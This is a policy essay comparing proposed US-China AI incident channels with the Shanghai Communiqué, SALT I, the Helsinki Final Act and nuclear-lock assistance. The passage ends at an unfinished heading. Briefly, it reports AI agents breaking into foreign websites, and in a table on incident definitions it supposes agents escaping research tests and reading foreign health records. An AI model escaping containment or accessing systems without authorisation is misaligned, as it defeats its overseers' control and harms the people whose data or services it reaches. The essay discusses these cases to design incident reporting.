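Each country has a reason to leave emissions cuts to others. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. With AI, a country keeps more of the benefit of its own caution. A Chinese laboratory that loses control of a model may well damage Chinese networks first, so Beijing would want it to run tests even if American laboratories ran none. This makes cooperation on AI easier to start but less necessary, except for dangers that spread quickly across borders, such as an engineered pathogen.

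Warming builds up over decades, so Beijing could suspend climate talks for three months without much effect on the temperature, but an AI agent could seriously damage a foreign power grid in an afternoon. If China stopped answering an incident channel after a visit to Taiwan, an AI accident could look like an attack. This risk to both countries ought to make suspending the channel less attractive, though Beijing has left crisis hotlines unanswered before.

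In the climate talks, Washington had to ask for China's cooperation because China was the larger emitter. In AI, neither side clearly needs the other more. American companies build the most capable models, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into websites abroad, so Beijing has a strong interest in American warnings. Washington worries about Chinese open models that terrorists could download. This mutual need is a better basis than Kerry had for keeping cooperation separate from disputes over values.

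Each government's beliefs about the balance may matter more than the actual balance. If Chinese leaders share their commentators' view that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared falling behind, they may ask for chips as they once asked for relief from solar sanctions. Trump's public reluctance to work closely with China at least makes him look less eager than Kerry did.

An AI channel also has no equivalent of the solar panels, because the United States could receive a notice about a runaway agent without buying anything from Xinjiang. McCaul's objection therefore applies much less to such a channel. The objection applies more to shared tools for filtering what users ask a model, because a censor could reuse them.

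The climate record suggests that disputes over Taiwan are a bigger threat to a channel on AI risk than a human rights law. China continued the climate talks after Biden signed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in December 2021, but suspended them eight months later over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China also gave Taiwan as its reason for dropping nuclear talks with Washington.

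## The Shanghai Communiqué and SALT I: agreements that record disagreement

The United States and China have dealt with each other for half a century without agreeing on Taiwan's status, although China has broken off climate and nuclear talks over the island. They managed this by recording the disagreement in their joint statements, starting with the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. Three months later, American and Soviet negotiators attached a list of unresolved points to SALT I, the missile freeze that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow. The communiqué's wording on Taiwan is still in use, but one of the American statements attached to SALT I led to charges of Soviet cheating within three years.

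### Two creeds in one document

When Nixon visited Beijing, the United States still recognised the rival Nationalist government in Taipei as the government of China. Work on a joint text had begun months earlier. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972* includes drafts from October 1971, and the first American draft has blanks for the dates of the visit.

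The final text, *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), opens with a statement of each side's views. The Chinese side goes first, declaring that "wherever there is oppression, there is resistance" and that the people want revolution. It backs the communists in Vietnam and denounces Japanese militarism. The American side supports "individual freedom and social progress", endorses a different peace plan for Vietnam and promises to maintain close ties with South Korea and Japan.

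The two sides speak jointly only after each has stated its own views. They acknowledge "essential differences" in their social systems and foreign policies, set out principles for relations between states, and agree that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. Putting the separate statements first helped both governments reassure their allies. North Korea could read that China still supported it, and South Korea could read the same about the United States.

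### "Acknowledges" and "does not challenge"

The passage on Taiwan also gives each side's position separately. The Chinese side calls Taiwan a province of China, describes its "liberation" as an internal affair and demands that all American forces leave. The American side "acknowledges" that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. It adds that the US government "does not challenge that position".

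Acknowledging a claim only means saying that someone makes it. A judge can acknowledge that a defendant says he is innocent and still convict him. "Does not challenge" goes a little further, because Washington gives up arguing against the claim without agreeing with it. The sentence also leaves open which government should rule the one China, so Beijing and Taipei could both accept it. Nobody had asked the people in Taiwan who wanted a separate state, and the sentence misstated their view.

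The American side also named the full withdrawal of its troops from Taiwan as its "ultimate objective" and said it would reduce their numbers in the meantime "as the tension in the area diminishes". The text doesn't specify how to measure tension, so Washington could largely set the pace itself.

### A stronger verb in 1979

The United States and China established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979 with a new communiqué. Its English text again used "acknowledges", this time for "the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text changed the verb from the 1972 *renshi*, which roughly means to be aware of something, to *chengren*, which can also mean to recognise or admit. Someone who read only the Chinese could reasonably think that Washington had accepted Beijing's claim.

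The White House noticed the change late. Oksenberg (1979), in *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, reported it to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, two days after relations began. Oksenberg, a China specialist on Brzezinski's staff, recalled that they had used only the English text during the final negotiations and had never seen the Chinese translation. The head of the American mission in Beijing had assured them that the translation posed no problems.

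Beijing probably chose the verb *chengren* deliberately. When Australia established relations with China in 1972, the Chinese side rejected weaker wording before the two governments settled on "acknowledges", following a British formula, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Translation and violence*. The Chinese version already used *chengren*.

In 1979 Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told a Senate hearing that Washington regarded the English text as binding. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) was still defending the weaker reading, pointing out that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had himself distinguished between "acknowledge" and "recognize" in October 1971. But the two countries could exchange ambassadors without settling the matter, because the choice of verb did not affect an ambassador's duties.

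### How SALT I sorted its disagreements

SALT I's agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. It also banned both sides from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans wanted this ban because they feared the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. The agreement did not define "light" or "heavy".

The published *Interim Agreement* (1972) comes with a record of what the negotiators said about its meaning, under three headings.

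| Heading | How it came about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | The heads of both delegations initialled it | Neither side will "significantly" increase the dimensions of its missile silos |
| Common understanding | One side stated it and the other replied that it agreed | "Significantly" means by more than 10–15% |
| Unilateral statement | One side stated it without the other's agreement | A missile is heavy if its volume is "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile |

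Both governments made unilateral statements. The Soviets claimed the right to build more missile submarines if America's NATO allies did. The Americans rejected the claim, and on the day of signing each side repeated its position.

A statement of this kind can be useful when it concerns the speaker's own conduct. The Americans warned that they might leave the companion treaty on missile defences if no fuller limits on offensive weapons followed within five years, and this warning could matter without Moscow's agreement. The statement on heavy missiles concerned what the Soviets could build, so it had no force without their consent.

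### The SS-19 and the charge of cheating

On 26 May 1972, the day SALT I was signed, the American delegation said it regretted that the Soviets would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. It then gave its own definition and said it expected the Soviets to "give due account" to it. The Soviets made clear that they did not agree.

In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-19, which was significantly larger than the light missile it was replacing, the SS-11, but made better use of the space inside the silo. As far as anyone could tell, the silos stayed within the agreed limit of a 10–15% increase in dimensions, but officials had never settled whether that limit applied to both depth and width or only one of them. A silo that is 15% deeper has 15% more volume, one that is 15% wider has about 32% more (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and one that is both has about 52% more.

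Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, told President Ford that Washington had "little legal basis" for alleging a violation. The United States had never explained what it meant by "significantly" in its unilateral statement, which the Soviets had rejected immediately. At the meeting, he called the Soviet deployment legal and noted that a planned American missile would be in the same class. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger found it ironic that the United States, having accepted its own statement, could violate it, but the Soviets could not. He said unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else".

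Senator Henry Jackson, who had tied Soviet trade to emigration, was holding hearings on whether Moscow had cheated. Kissinger believed Jackson wanted evidence to use against the next treaty. But Jackson had some reason to feel misled. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, had told him in writing that the Soviets could enlarge their light missiles by only about 30%, a figure Moscow had never agreed to.

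The charge persisted for years. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper later released by the CIA, cites analyses of Soviet "negotiating deception" in May 1972. But in 1979 the State Department, in a report printed with the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, concluded that the SS-19's size was not a violation. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article about an earlier report, quoted a less comforting assessment that the Soviets were "pushing right out to the edges".

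Sidney Graybeal, who had taken part in the negotiations, told the senators that the Soviets had refused a limit on volume because they knew how big the SS-19 would be. The Americans had settled for a limit on silo dimensions, which kept the SS-9 out of an SS-11 silo. He said nobody at the time "should have dreamed" that this limit would also keep out the SS-19. If he was right, the American negotiators knew what they had failed to get, and any deception was in how officials presented the agreement at home.

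### Unclear status and unclear duties

The two agreements suggest that ambiguity about status or principle can last a long time, because each side can keep its own reading without acting on it. Ambiguity about what a party must do causes trouble sooner, because once one government has put a missile in a silo, the other has to decide whether to complain.

Two other disputes from the 1972 agreements do not fit this pattern. The treaty on missile defences banned both sides from testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning as part of a defence against ballistic missiles. The Americans explained the phrase in a unilateral statement that exempted radars used to measure tests, and the Soviets did not reject it. In 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles at a test range, which might have violated the treaty yet been allowed under the American statement. When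 the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets denied breaking the rule, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

The treaty also allowed radars for testing missile defences only at existing or agreed test ranges. Before signing, the Americans gave the Soviets a list of ranges, which the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected. In October 1975 a new radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the list. The two governments eventually agreed that Kamchatka counted as a range and that the Soviet Union had only one other. They also agreed on how the rule on new ranges worked.

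These duties were just as unclear as the one on heavy missiles, but less was at stake. The SS-19 was a major new weapon, while the State Department did not consider the location of the Kamchatka radar strategically significant. The two governments could also take such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up under SALT I that met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Ambassador Robert Buchheim told the senators that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language there, including the word "cheat", but reacted badly to public accusations.

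The commission met in private, which made it easier to settle disputes but harder to reassure Congress. The Soviets objected when Washington published a compliance report in 1978, even though senators could hardly judge the next treaty without knowing how well the last one had worked. Private talks also could not stop a government from changing its own interpretation of a treaty. In the 1980s, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the Reagan administration claimed that a "broad interpretation" of the missile defence treaty allowed more testing in space, a reading that was later repudiated.

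Ambiguity about status can also turn into a dispute about conduct. China treats visits to Taiwan by senior American politicians as a violation of its sovereignty. The United States has only acknowledged China's claim to Taiwan and does not think it has promised to prevent such visits. China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 came from this kind of disagreement. Distinguishing status from conduct therefore helps predict where trouble is likely to start, but it can't show that a vague principle is safe.

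### Buying time or storing up conflict

Supporters of constructive ambiguity argue that it lets governments act on what they agree about before settling the rest. An article in The Generation describes how negotiators used it in an Israeli–Palestinian framework. Each side could claim to have won concessions, and the hope was that trust would grow before they faced the hardest questions. The article also describes the method as "postponing hard choices".

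Postponing a dispute helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. After the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States and China opened embassies and built up trade. The Soviets deployed the SS-19 after SALT I, but they also negotiated with the United States to define heavy missiles properly, and SALT II distinguished them from light ones by launch weight and payload weight.

Delay can also favour one side. In *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, Pehar (2005) found that the main negotiators at the Rambouillet talks on Kosovo's status implicitly took a "power-centric" view of ambiguity. A government that thinks this way may accept a vague clause because it expects to be strong enough to impose its own reading later. If Beijing sees the Taiwan wording this way, the verb in the Chinese text becomes more valuable to it over time.

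In *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, Pehar treats a dispute over a text's meaning as a conflict of beliefs and argues that only shared beliefs can assure the parties that the ambiguity will go away. The dispute over the SS-19 partly supports him, because both delegations knew they disagreed about larger missiles and had not simply misunderstood each other. But SALT II suggests that shared beliefs are not always necessary. Moscow and Washington agreed on a dividing line that allowed the SS-19, although they still held very different views of nuclear strategy.

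### Whether printing a creed endorses it

The parallel statements in the Shanghai Communiqué mostly showed where the two governments disagreed. Critics of engagement might expect such statements to confer the most legitimacy, since they put an authoritarian government's beliefs in a document that a democracy helped to issue. But the communiqué attributes each belief to the side that held it, so Nixon did not endorse revolution and Zhou did not endorse individual freedom. A communiqué with only common points would also have left out the American sentence on freedom.

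Equal space in the communiqué implied equal rank, which was valuable to a government that Washington did not yet recognise. But a visit from an American president had already shown the world that Beijing mattered, probably more effectively than the communiqué's layout did.

The larger concession was in the part that both sides adopted. Nixon agreed that countries should deal with each other "regardless of their social systems", on five principles that China had promoted since the 1950s: respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Chinese officials could later answer American criticism of repression by pointing out that Washington had accepted non-interference. Beijing could use the word "respect" from September 2026 in the same way.

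SALT I's unilateral statements did little for the legitimacy of Soviet rule because they dealt with missiles and submarines. They were more of a risk to the agreement's standing in the United States, because a reader who saw the American definition of a heavy missile printed after the articles could easily mistake it for one of the terms. Senator John Glenn complained that the Soviets had "rubbed our noses in that one" and feared that SALT II would repeat the mistake. Buchheim agreed that such statements helped tell Moscow what Washington meant, but warned the senators never to think that they bound the Soviets.

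### "Human control" and "AI incident" as treaty terms

"Human control" works much like the Taiwan wording as long as it remains a principle. An American president can agree with Xi's calls for it without changing any weapons.

The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in 2024 is closer to a duty, and people already describe it in different ways. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the published sentence covers only decisions to use them. If China let an AI system sort radar data and warn of incoming missiles but left the launch order to Xi, it would break the newspaper's version but not the published one. If American officials used the broader version in Congress, as Laird did with his 30%, a senator could later accuse Beijing of breaking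 a promise it never made.

Negotiators could turn the principle into a duty by specifying which decisions need a human, what that person must be shown, and how much time they must have to think. Checking compliance would be much harder than checking missile silos, which satellites can photograph. A satellite image can't show whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or just approved it.

"AI incident" needs a clearer definition because the definition determines when a government should send a warning. Experts suggest different triggers in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, expects one to be an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes both deliberate attacks using AI and unexpected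 behaviour during AI research. They were suggesting what the channel might cover, not drafting rules, but if applied literally, their suggestions would require warnings about different events.

| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Attack, or unexpected behaviour in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a research test and reads foreign health records, but nothing stops working | Notify | Probably not | Notify |
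| A company's customer service agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Notify | Notify | Probably not |
| A model tries to escape from a sealed test and fails | No | No | Notify |

In the first case, Washington might stay silent because nobody had been hurt. If Beijing expected to be notified of any unauthorised access, it could take the silence as concealment, or even as a sign of an attack. If notification were voluntary, Washington's silence would not be a legal breach, but Beijing would still be suspicious.

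The two governments could borrow from SALT I by initialling a short list of examples that both agree count as incidents. Where they cannot agree on a threshold, each could state its own, as long as it told its legislature that the other side had not accepted that threshold. A small technical group could then meet privately to settle unclear cases, as the commission did with Kamchatka.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a channel for "serious incidents" involving each country's models. "Serious" is open to interpretation, as "significantly" was in 1972, and it would be easier to agree on a definition before the first disputed incident than after it.

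## The Helsinki Final Act: a security bargain with human rights in it

In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, each government stated its own values separately. In the Helsinki Final Act, signed on 1 August 1975, 35 states instead wrote human rights into the joint text of a security agreement. Critics thought the Act gave the Soviet Union legitimacy in exchange for promises Moscow would ignore. Many historians now think it weakened Soviet rule, although they disagree about how much.

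### Three baskets and ten principles

Moscow first proposed a European security conference in 1954, but the idea gained little support until the late 1960s (Snyder, 2010, *Jerry, Don't Go*). Brezhnev wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, while Western governments wanted people and information to move more freely across them. Negotiations opened in Helsinki in July 1973 and continued in Geneva, where diplomats worked through thousands of proposals and drafts.

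The negotiators sorted the subjects into three "baskets". The first covered security, including ten principles for relations between states. The second covered economic and scientific cooperation. The third contained practical promises on human contacts, such as reuniting families, allowing marriages between citizens of different countries and improving conditions for journalists. Human rights were also in the security basket, as Principle VII, so Moscow could not present the principles on frontiers as the whole security bargain.

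The most disputed principles in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) favoured different readers:

| Principle | What the states accepted | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Each state may choose its own political system; frontiers can change peacefully and by agreement | Moscow for the first part, West Germany for the second |
| III | Nobody will assault another state's frontiers | Moscow |
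| VI | No intervention in another state's internal affairs | Moscow |
| VII | Respect for freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief; individuals may "know and act upon" their rights | Dissidents and Western governments |

West Germany cared about peaceful change because it hoped to reunite with East Germany, which the Act's ban on assaulting frontiers did not rule out. In *The Final Act*, Michael Cotey Morgan argues that the agreement set rules for revising the status quo. He rejects the shorthand, often used by historians, that the Act was a trade in which the West ratified borders and Moscow accepted language on rights.

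The Act has no rule for cases where non-intervention and human rights conflict. It gives all ten principles equal weight and requires each to be interpreted in light of the others. If an American diplomat asked about a jailed writer, a Soviet official could call the question interference, and the American could reply that Principle VII made it a proper subject. Most people at the time expected non-intervention to win such arguments, according to a review of Daniel Thomas's book *The Helsinki Effect*. The unclear duty led to years of complaints, as it had with heavy missiles under SALT I, but this time the West wanted to be able to complain.

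### The objection that signing legitimized Soviet rule

Gerald Ford faced strong opposition at home as he prepared to sign the Act. Snyder reports that a sample of White House mail contained 558 letters against the Act and 32 in favour. Ronald Reagan, a former governor of California, said Ford's trip had put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". Senator Henry Jackson called the agreement one-sided. George Ball, a former under secretary of state, thought toasts in Helsinki would help sanctify the division of Germany. The exiled Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn called Ford's position a betrayal of Eastern Europe.

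Groups representing Americans of Polish, Ukrainian and Baltic descent compared the trip to the 1945 Yalta conference, which many of them blamed for leaving Eastern Europe to Stalin. William Safire of the New York Times made the same comparison, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank.

Some critics objected on legal grounds, believing Ford would be recognising the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which Washington had refused to accept since 1940. Ford answered them at the White House on 25 July, the day before he left. He said the document was not a treaty and American policy on the Baltic states would not change (Ford, 1975, *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans of Eastern European Background*).

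He was right on both points. He was less convincing when he cited Principle IV, which bars recognition of one participant's seizure of another's territory. The Baltic republics were not participants, and the clause concerned future conduct. American policy protected the republics, and the Act did not change that policy.

The political objection was harder to answer, because a summit could make Soviet control look acceptable without changing anyone's legal position. Ford replied that Western countries already practised what the Act required, so they were giving up nothing, while the Soviet bloc was publicly promising more freedom. Those promises, he said, would give the world a "yardstick", and if everything failed, "Europe will be no worse off than it is now".

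That last claim assumes the West gave up nothing by holding the ceremony, which his critics denied. Brezhnev saw the signing as a victory "unprecedented in history" that affirmed his country's legitimacy, according to *The Final Act*, Ewing's review of Morgan's book. Kissinger had warned Ford in a memo that the solemnity of the occasion would favour Moscow, whose message was simply that peace had arrived. The New York Times pointed out that Moscow would get its summit at once, while the West would wait years to find out whether the Soviets kept their word. People who oppose giving China chips in return for safety promises worry about the same difference in timing.

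But the summit gave the Soviets less than the critics feared. They had already secured many of their aims in treaties with West Germany, as Snyder points out, and Ford's government never explained this well to the public. Helsinki brought them ceremony and some prestige, but few new rights over territory.

### Staying quiet before the summit

The White House softened its own criticism even though the agreement included human rights. In June 1975 American trade unions invited Ford to a banquet in honour of Solzhenitsyn. The State Department and National Security Council staff advised him not to go, partly to avoid offending the Soviets. His press secretary blamed a crowded schedule for his absence, but reporters noted that Ford had found time for the footballer Pelé. One of Ford's aides, Max Friedersdorf, wrote that if détente was too fragile to survive such a meeting, it would "fall on some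 other account".

On 26 July Ford left out of his departure speech a sentence saying that the United States had never recognised the Soviet incorporation of the Baltic states and would not do so at Helsinki. He had told his White House guests the same thing the day before, but the press already had the full draft and noticed the cut. According to Kissinger's biographer Walter Isaacson, whom Snyder cites, Kissinger considered the sentence an insult to Moscow and insisted that Ford not say it.

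American officials also seem to have toned down their criticism of China before the Glasgow climate summit, where human rights were not in the text. In both cases, people who wanted a meeting to go well avoided subjects that might spoil it. The Helsinki rights clause did not remove that temptation in 1975, but it did give later governments something to quote.

### What dissidents did with the text

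The Act required each state to publish the text and make it known "as widely as possible". The Soviet government complied by printing it in full in Pravda and Izvestia. A reader in Moscow could learn from an official newspaper that the government had confirmed that individuals have a right to act on their rights. The Russian text was one of six original versions, so officials could not easily blame its wording on a foreign translation.

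In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. Its members collected reports of abuses, compared them with the promises in the Act and sent them to the governments that had signed. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia formed similar groups. The authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. In September 1982 the few members still active in Moscow disbanded the group.

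In Czechoslovakia, some 240 people signed Charter 77, a petition made public in January 1977 that asked the government to respect rights it had accepted at Helsinki and in two UN covenants. In Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life*, a Czech writer who refused to sign recalls that he objected to a sentence proposing dialogue with the authorities, but admired the tactic of holding the government to its commitments. Pavel Kohout and Ludvík Vaculík, two of the petition's main authors, were former communists who understood how badly the regime wanted Western recognition. The regime regarded Helsinki as its victory because the West had accepted the Soviet empire as a partner, so public reminders of its promises were embarrassing.

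This complicates the legitimacy objection. The critics of 1975 were right that communist governments wanted recognition from Helsinki. But a government that boasts about signing an agreement finds it harder to dismiss the parts it dislikes, so the agreement that gave these governments recognition also exposed them to pressure.

The signatories had also agreed to meet again to review how well they were keeping to the Act. Dissidents compiled thick dossiers that Western delegations could use at these conferences, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*. The first conference opened in Belgrade in 1977 and ended with a document that did not mention human rights. Others opened in Madrid in 1980 and Vienna in 1986. The Centre for European Reform's *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025) calls the first decade's review meetings unproductive and says the communist bloc began to take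 its commitments seriously only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

People who relied on the text suffered for it during those ten years. The Act had confirmed their right to act on their rights, but none of the signatories could protect a Soviet citizen who did. A democracy that asks for a rights clause should expect some people to go to prison for relying on it. The diplomats who negotiate the clause don't share that risk, though the people who rely on it may accept it willingly, as Orlov did.

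### Did the "Helsinki effect" bring down communist rule?

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, made the strongest case for the Act's influence. He argued that it transformed the agenda of East–West relations and gave opposition forces a common platform, which made one-party rule harder to sustain and contributed significantly to the largely peaceful revolutions of 1989. He drew on government and non-government sources and connected the Helsinki norms to Charter 77, the Polish trade union movement Solidarity, and Gorbachev's reforms.

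Charter 77 fits the argument well because it was based on promises the state had made. Solidarity is a harder case. It grew out of strikes in 1980 that began over meat prices and the firing of a shipyard worker, and Polish workers had struck over prices before Helsinki. The norms may have helped the union find allies and describe its demands, but workers would have been angry about meat prices without the Final Act.

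Economic trouble is therefore one of the main rival explanations for the end of the Cold War. Blanton, in *The End of the Cold War*, lists economic disparity alongside internal reform and diplomacy. He also warns against "retrospective determinism", the habit of treating what happened as inevitable. Sempa, in *The Final Act*, a hostile review of Morgan's book, credits Reagan. He points to American support for anti-communist rebels, efforts with Saudi Arabia to use oil to weaken the Soviet economy, and a military build-up that Moscow could not afford to match. He adds that the Soviets invaded Afghanistan and kept dissidents in psychiatric wards during détente, so Helsinki did not restrain them at first.

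The historian Vladislav Zubok gives more weight to Gorbachev's choices. Introducing a set of reviews reposted in Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), he calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history" and attributes the speed of the collapse to badly managed reforms. European détente also brought the Soviet state income as well as criticism because, as Zubok notes, it helped Moscow build a profitable network of oil and gas pipelines.

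Later archival historians mostly make narrower claims than Thomas. Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, argues that a network of activists across borders made human rights central to East–West diplomacy. She attributes the network's growth to the Act's promises on rights and human contacts and to its follow-up meetings, and stresses that few people foresaw this in 1975. Morgan, in *The Final Act*, argues that the agreement undermined the Soviet bloc's legitimacy instead of restoring it, but also concludes, in a passage Zubok quotes, that it "did not cause the end of the Cold War". Gottfried Niedhart, another reviewer, thinks even Morgan claims too much and finds insufficient proof that the Act was crucial.

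The dates are evidence against any simple version of the Helsinki effect. Signing the Act in 1975 was not enough to ease repression soon afterwards. The Moscow group was gone by 1982, and Jewish emigration had almost stopped by 1984. Romania also signed, and its dictator ruled harshly until a violent uprising in 1989. A country also didn't need to sign for communism to fall there. Albania stayed out of the conference, and its communists lost power within a few years of the others. Albania is only one small country, and events among its neighbours surely influenced it, but its case suggests that the Act was not essential.

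Still, Gorbachev did use the Act. According to Diplomatizzando, he argued to more conservative colleagues that real détente with the West required releasing dissidents and opening up Soviet society. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, quoted in CEPA's *Reliquary* (2025), observes that Gorbachev could say his reforms merely carried out principles the Soviet Union had already accepted. Gorbachev might have found another justification without the Act. The evidence suggests that the Act could not bring a reformer to power, but that it helped activists organise and made reform easier to defend once a reformer was in charge.

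### Whether the same conditions exist in China

The Act became useful because the government published its promises at home, some citizens were willing to quote them, Western governments raised those citizens' cases at scheduled meetings, and the rulers wanted Western approval enough to keep attending.

China's constitution already promises freedom of speech, and since 2004 it has also stated that the government respects and protects human rights. Citizens have tried to use such language much as the Czechoslovaks did. In December 2008 about 300 people signed Charter 08, a call for constitutional democracy and human rights whose name echoed Charter 77. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, who helped write it, to 11 years in prison for inciting subversion of state power. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017. By then the authorities had also arrested many of the lawyers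 who took on rights cases. Some people in China would surely use a new promise, but they have far less room to organise than the Charter 77 signatories, who had little themselves.

The UN Human Rights Council also reviews every UN member state periodically, and most recently reviewed China in January 2024. But this review is not part of any security bargain. At the Helsinki meetings, governments discussed prisoners in the same process that covered frontiers and trade, so a government that walked out over human rights would also have left talks it valued. Beijing risks much less by dismissing criticism at the Council.

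China's leaders also want a different kind of recognition. Zubok suggests that Brezhnev and the Soviet elite saw themselves as Europeans and thought it natural to join a European order. He writes that China's leadership has always resisted principles of legitimacy based on the Final Act, and resists them even more today. When Beijing asks Washington for "respect", it means acceptance of its political system. Brezhnev wanted that too, and Principles I and VI gave him some of it. But he had staked so much personal prestige on the conference that he pushed to finish it quickly even as the risks became clearer, which gave Western negotiators an advantage. Nothing in the AI talks appears to matter as much to Xi, so demanding a human rights clause would more likely end the negotiation than change the text.

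Two of Helsinki's procedures would be easier to borrow because they do not require China to accept anything about rights. Washington and Beijing could publish one agreed text of their AI commitments in both languages and set dates for reviewing how each side has carried them out. So far they have published no common text. A common text would at least let Chinese engineers quote their government's safety promises to their employers, which is much less dangerous in China than quoting its promises on free speech.

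## Nuclear safety assistance, and which AI safety work can be shared

Governments negotiated a declaration at Helsinki, and some have also given rivals technical help against a shared danger, such as ways to keep nuclear weapons and materials under control. Technical help carries an added risk that the recipient will use the knowledge for something else. American experts gave such help to the Soviet Union and later to China, and researchers who study cooperation on AI safety now look to these cases for guidance.

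### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is an electronic lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon won't detonate unless someone enters the right code, which leaders can keep from the troops who handle the weapon. A terrorist who steals it, or an officer who decides to start a war on his own, can't set it off.

The United States had a selfish reason to want such locks on Soviet weapons. An unauthorized launch could have killed millions of Americans, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that Soviet leaders had not ordered the launch. A lock reduces this danger without making the warhead more powerful or the missile more accurate.

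*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why the United States shares this kind of technology with some rivals and not others. Washington gave Moscow basic PAL designs in the early 1960s but did not share the technology with China or Pakistan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) summarizes part of Ding's explanation, which is that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact between experts also helped cooperation with the Soviet Union succeed, and the lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

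Prior contact between specialists probably matters more when the technology is complex. An engineer can explain a simple lock in a lecture, but fitting a complex one inside a warhead takes repeated advice, during which either side might reveal its own warhead design. A government is more likely to allow such advice between specialists who already know what they may discuss.

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, and he brought a Chinese request for PAL technology back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty bans assistance to states without nuclear weapons,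 and China had tested one in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted. By 1994 Siegfried Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with the locks. If they were right, the refusal only delayed China and left American engineers knowing less about how it controlled its weapons.

RAND reports that American policymakers had a different fear about Pakistan, that better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. A government that worries about theft may store warheads apart from their missiles, and a good lock removes one reason to do so. The locks would then do only what their designers intended, but the recipient would take more risks because of them.

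### From accelerator physics to plutonium accounting

Contact between American and Chinese nuclear scientists grew out of ordinary physics research. A Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in 1978, and Chinese researchers later worked at its particle accelerator. From 1984, the Energy Department also trained Chinese specialists in nuclear safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material to detect any that goes missing. Five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories by 1994. According to Hecker, this group formed the foundation of China's safeguards system.

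Hecker wanted to work with the weapons designers too. He had seen how poorly guarded Russian nuclear material was after the Soviet collapse and feared similar problems in China. Chinese warheads also appeared to lack "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside accidentally goes off at a single point.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Their hosts proposed joint work on safeguards, but also on shock waves, computational physics and laser fusion. Weapons laboratories use the last three to understand warheads they can no longer test. Hecker recommended starting with scientific research because he thought that was the best way to build trust. During the visit, the academy conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling its guests. Hecker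 later learned from a history of the Chinese program that the test had demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads.

The State Department limited the initial program to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six American agencies supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

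The narrow scope made misuse unlikely, since accounting for plutonium does not teach anyone to design a warhead. But Hecker complains that the Americans lost their close ties with the weapons scientists because of it. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on safeguards and related subjects. The safest topics therefore interested few of the people who looked after China's warheads.

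### The Cox Report

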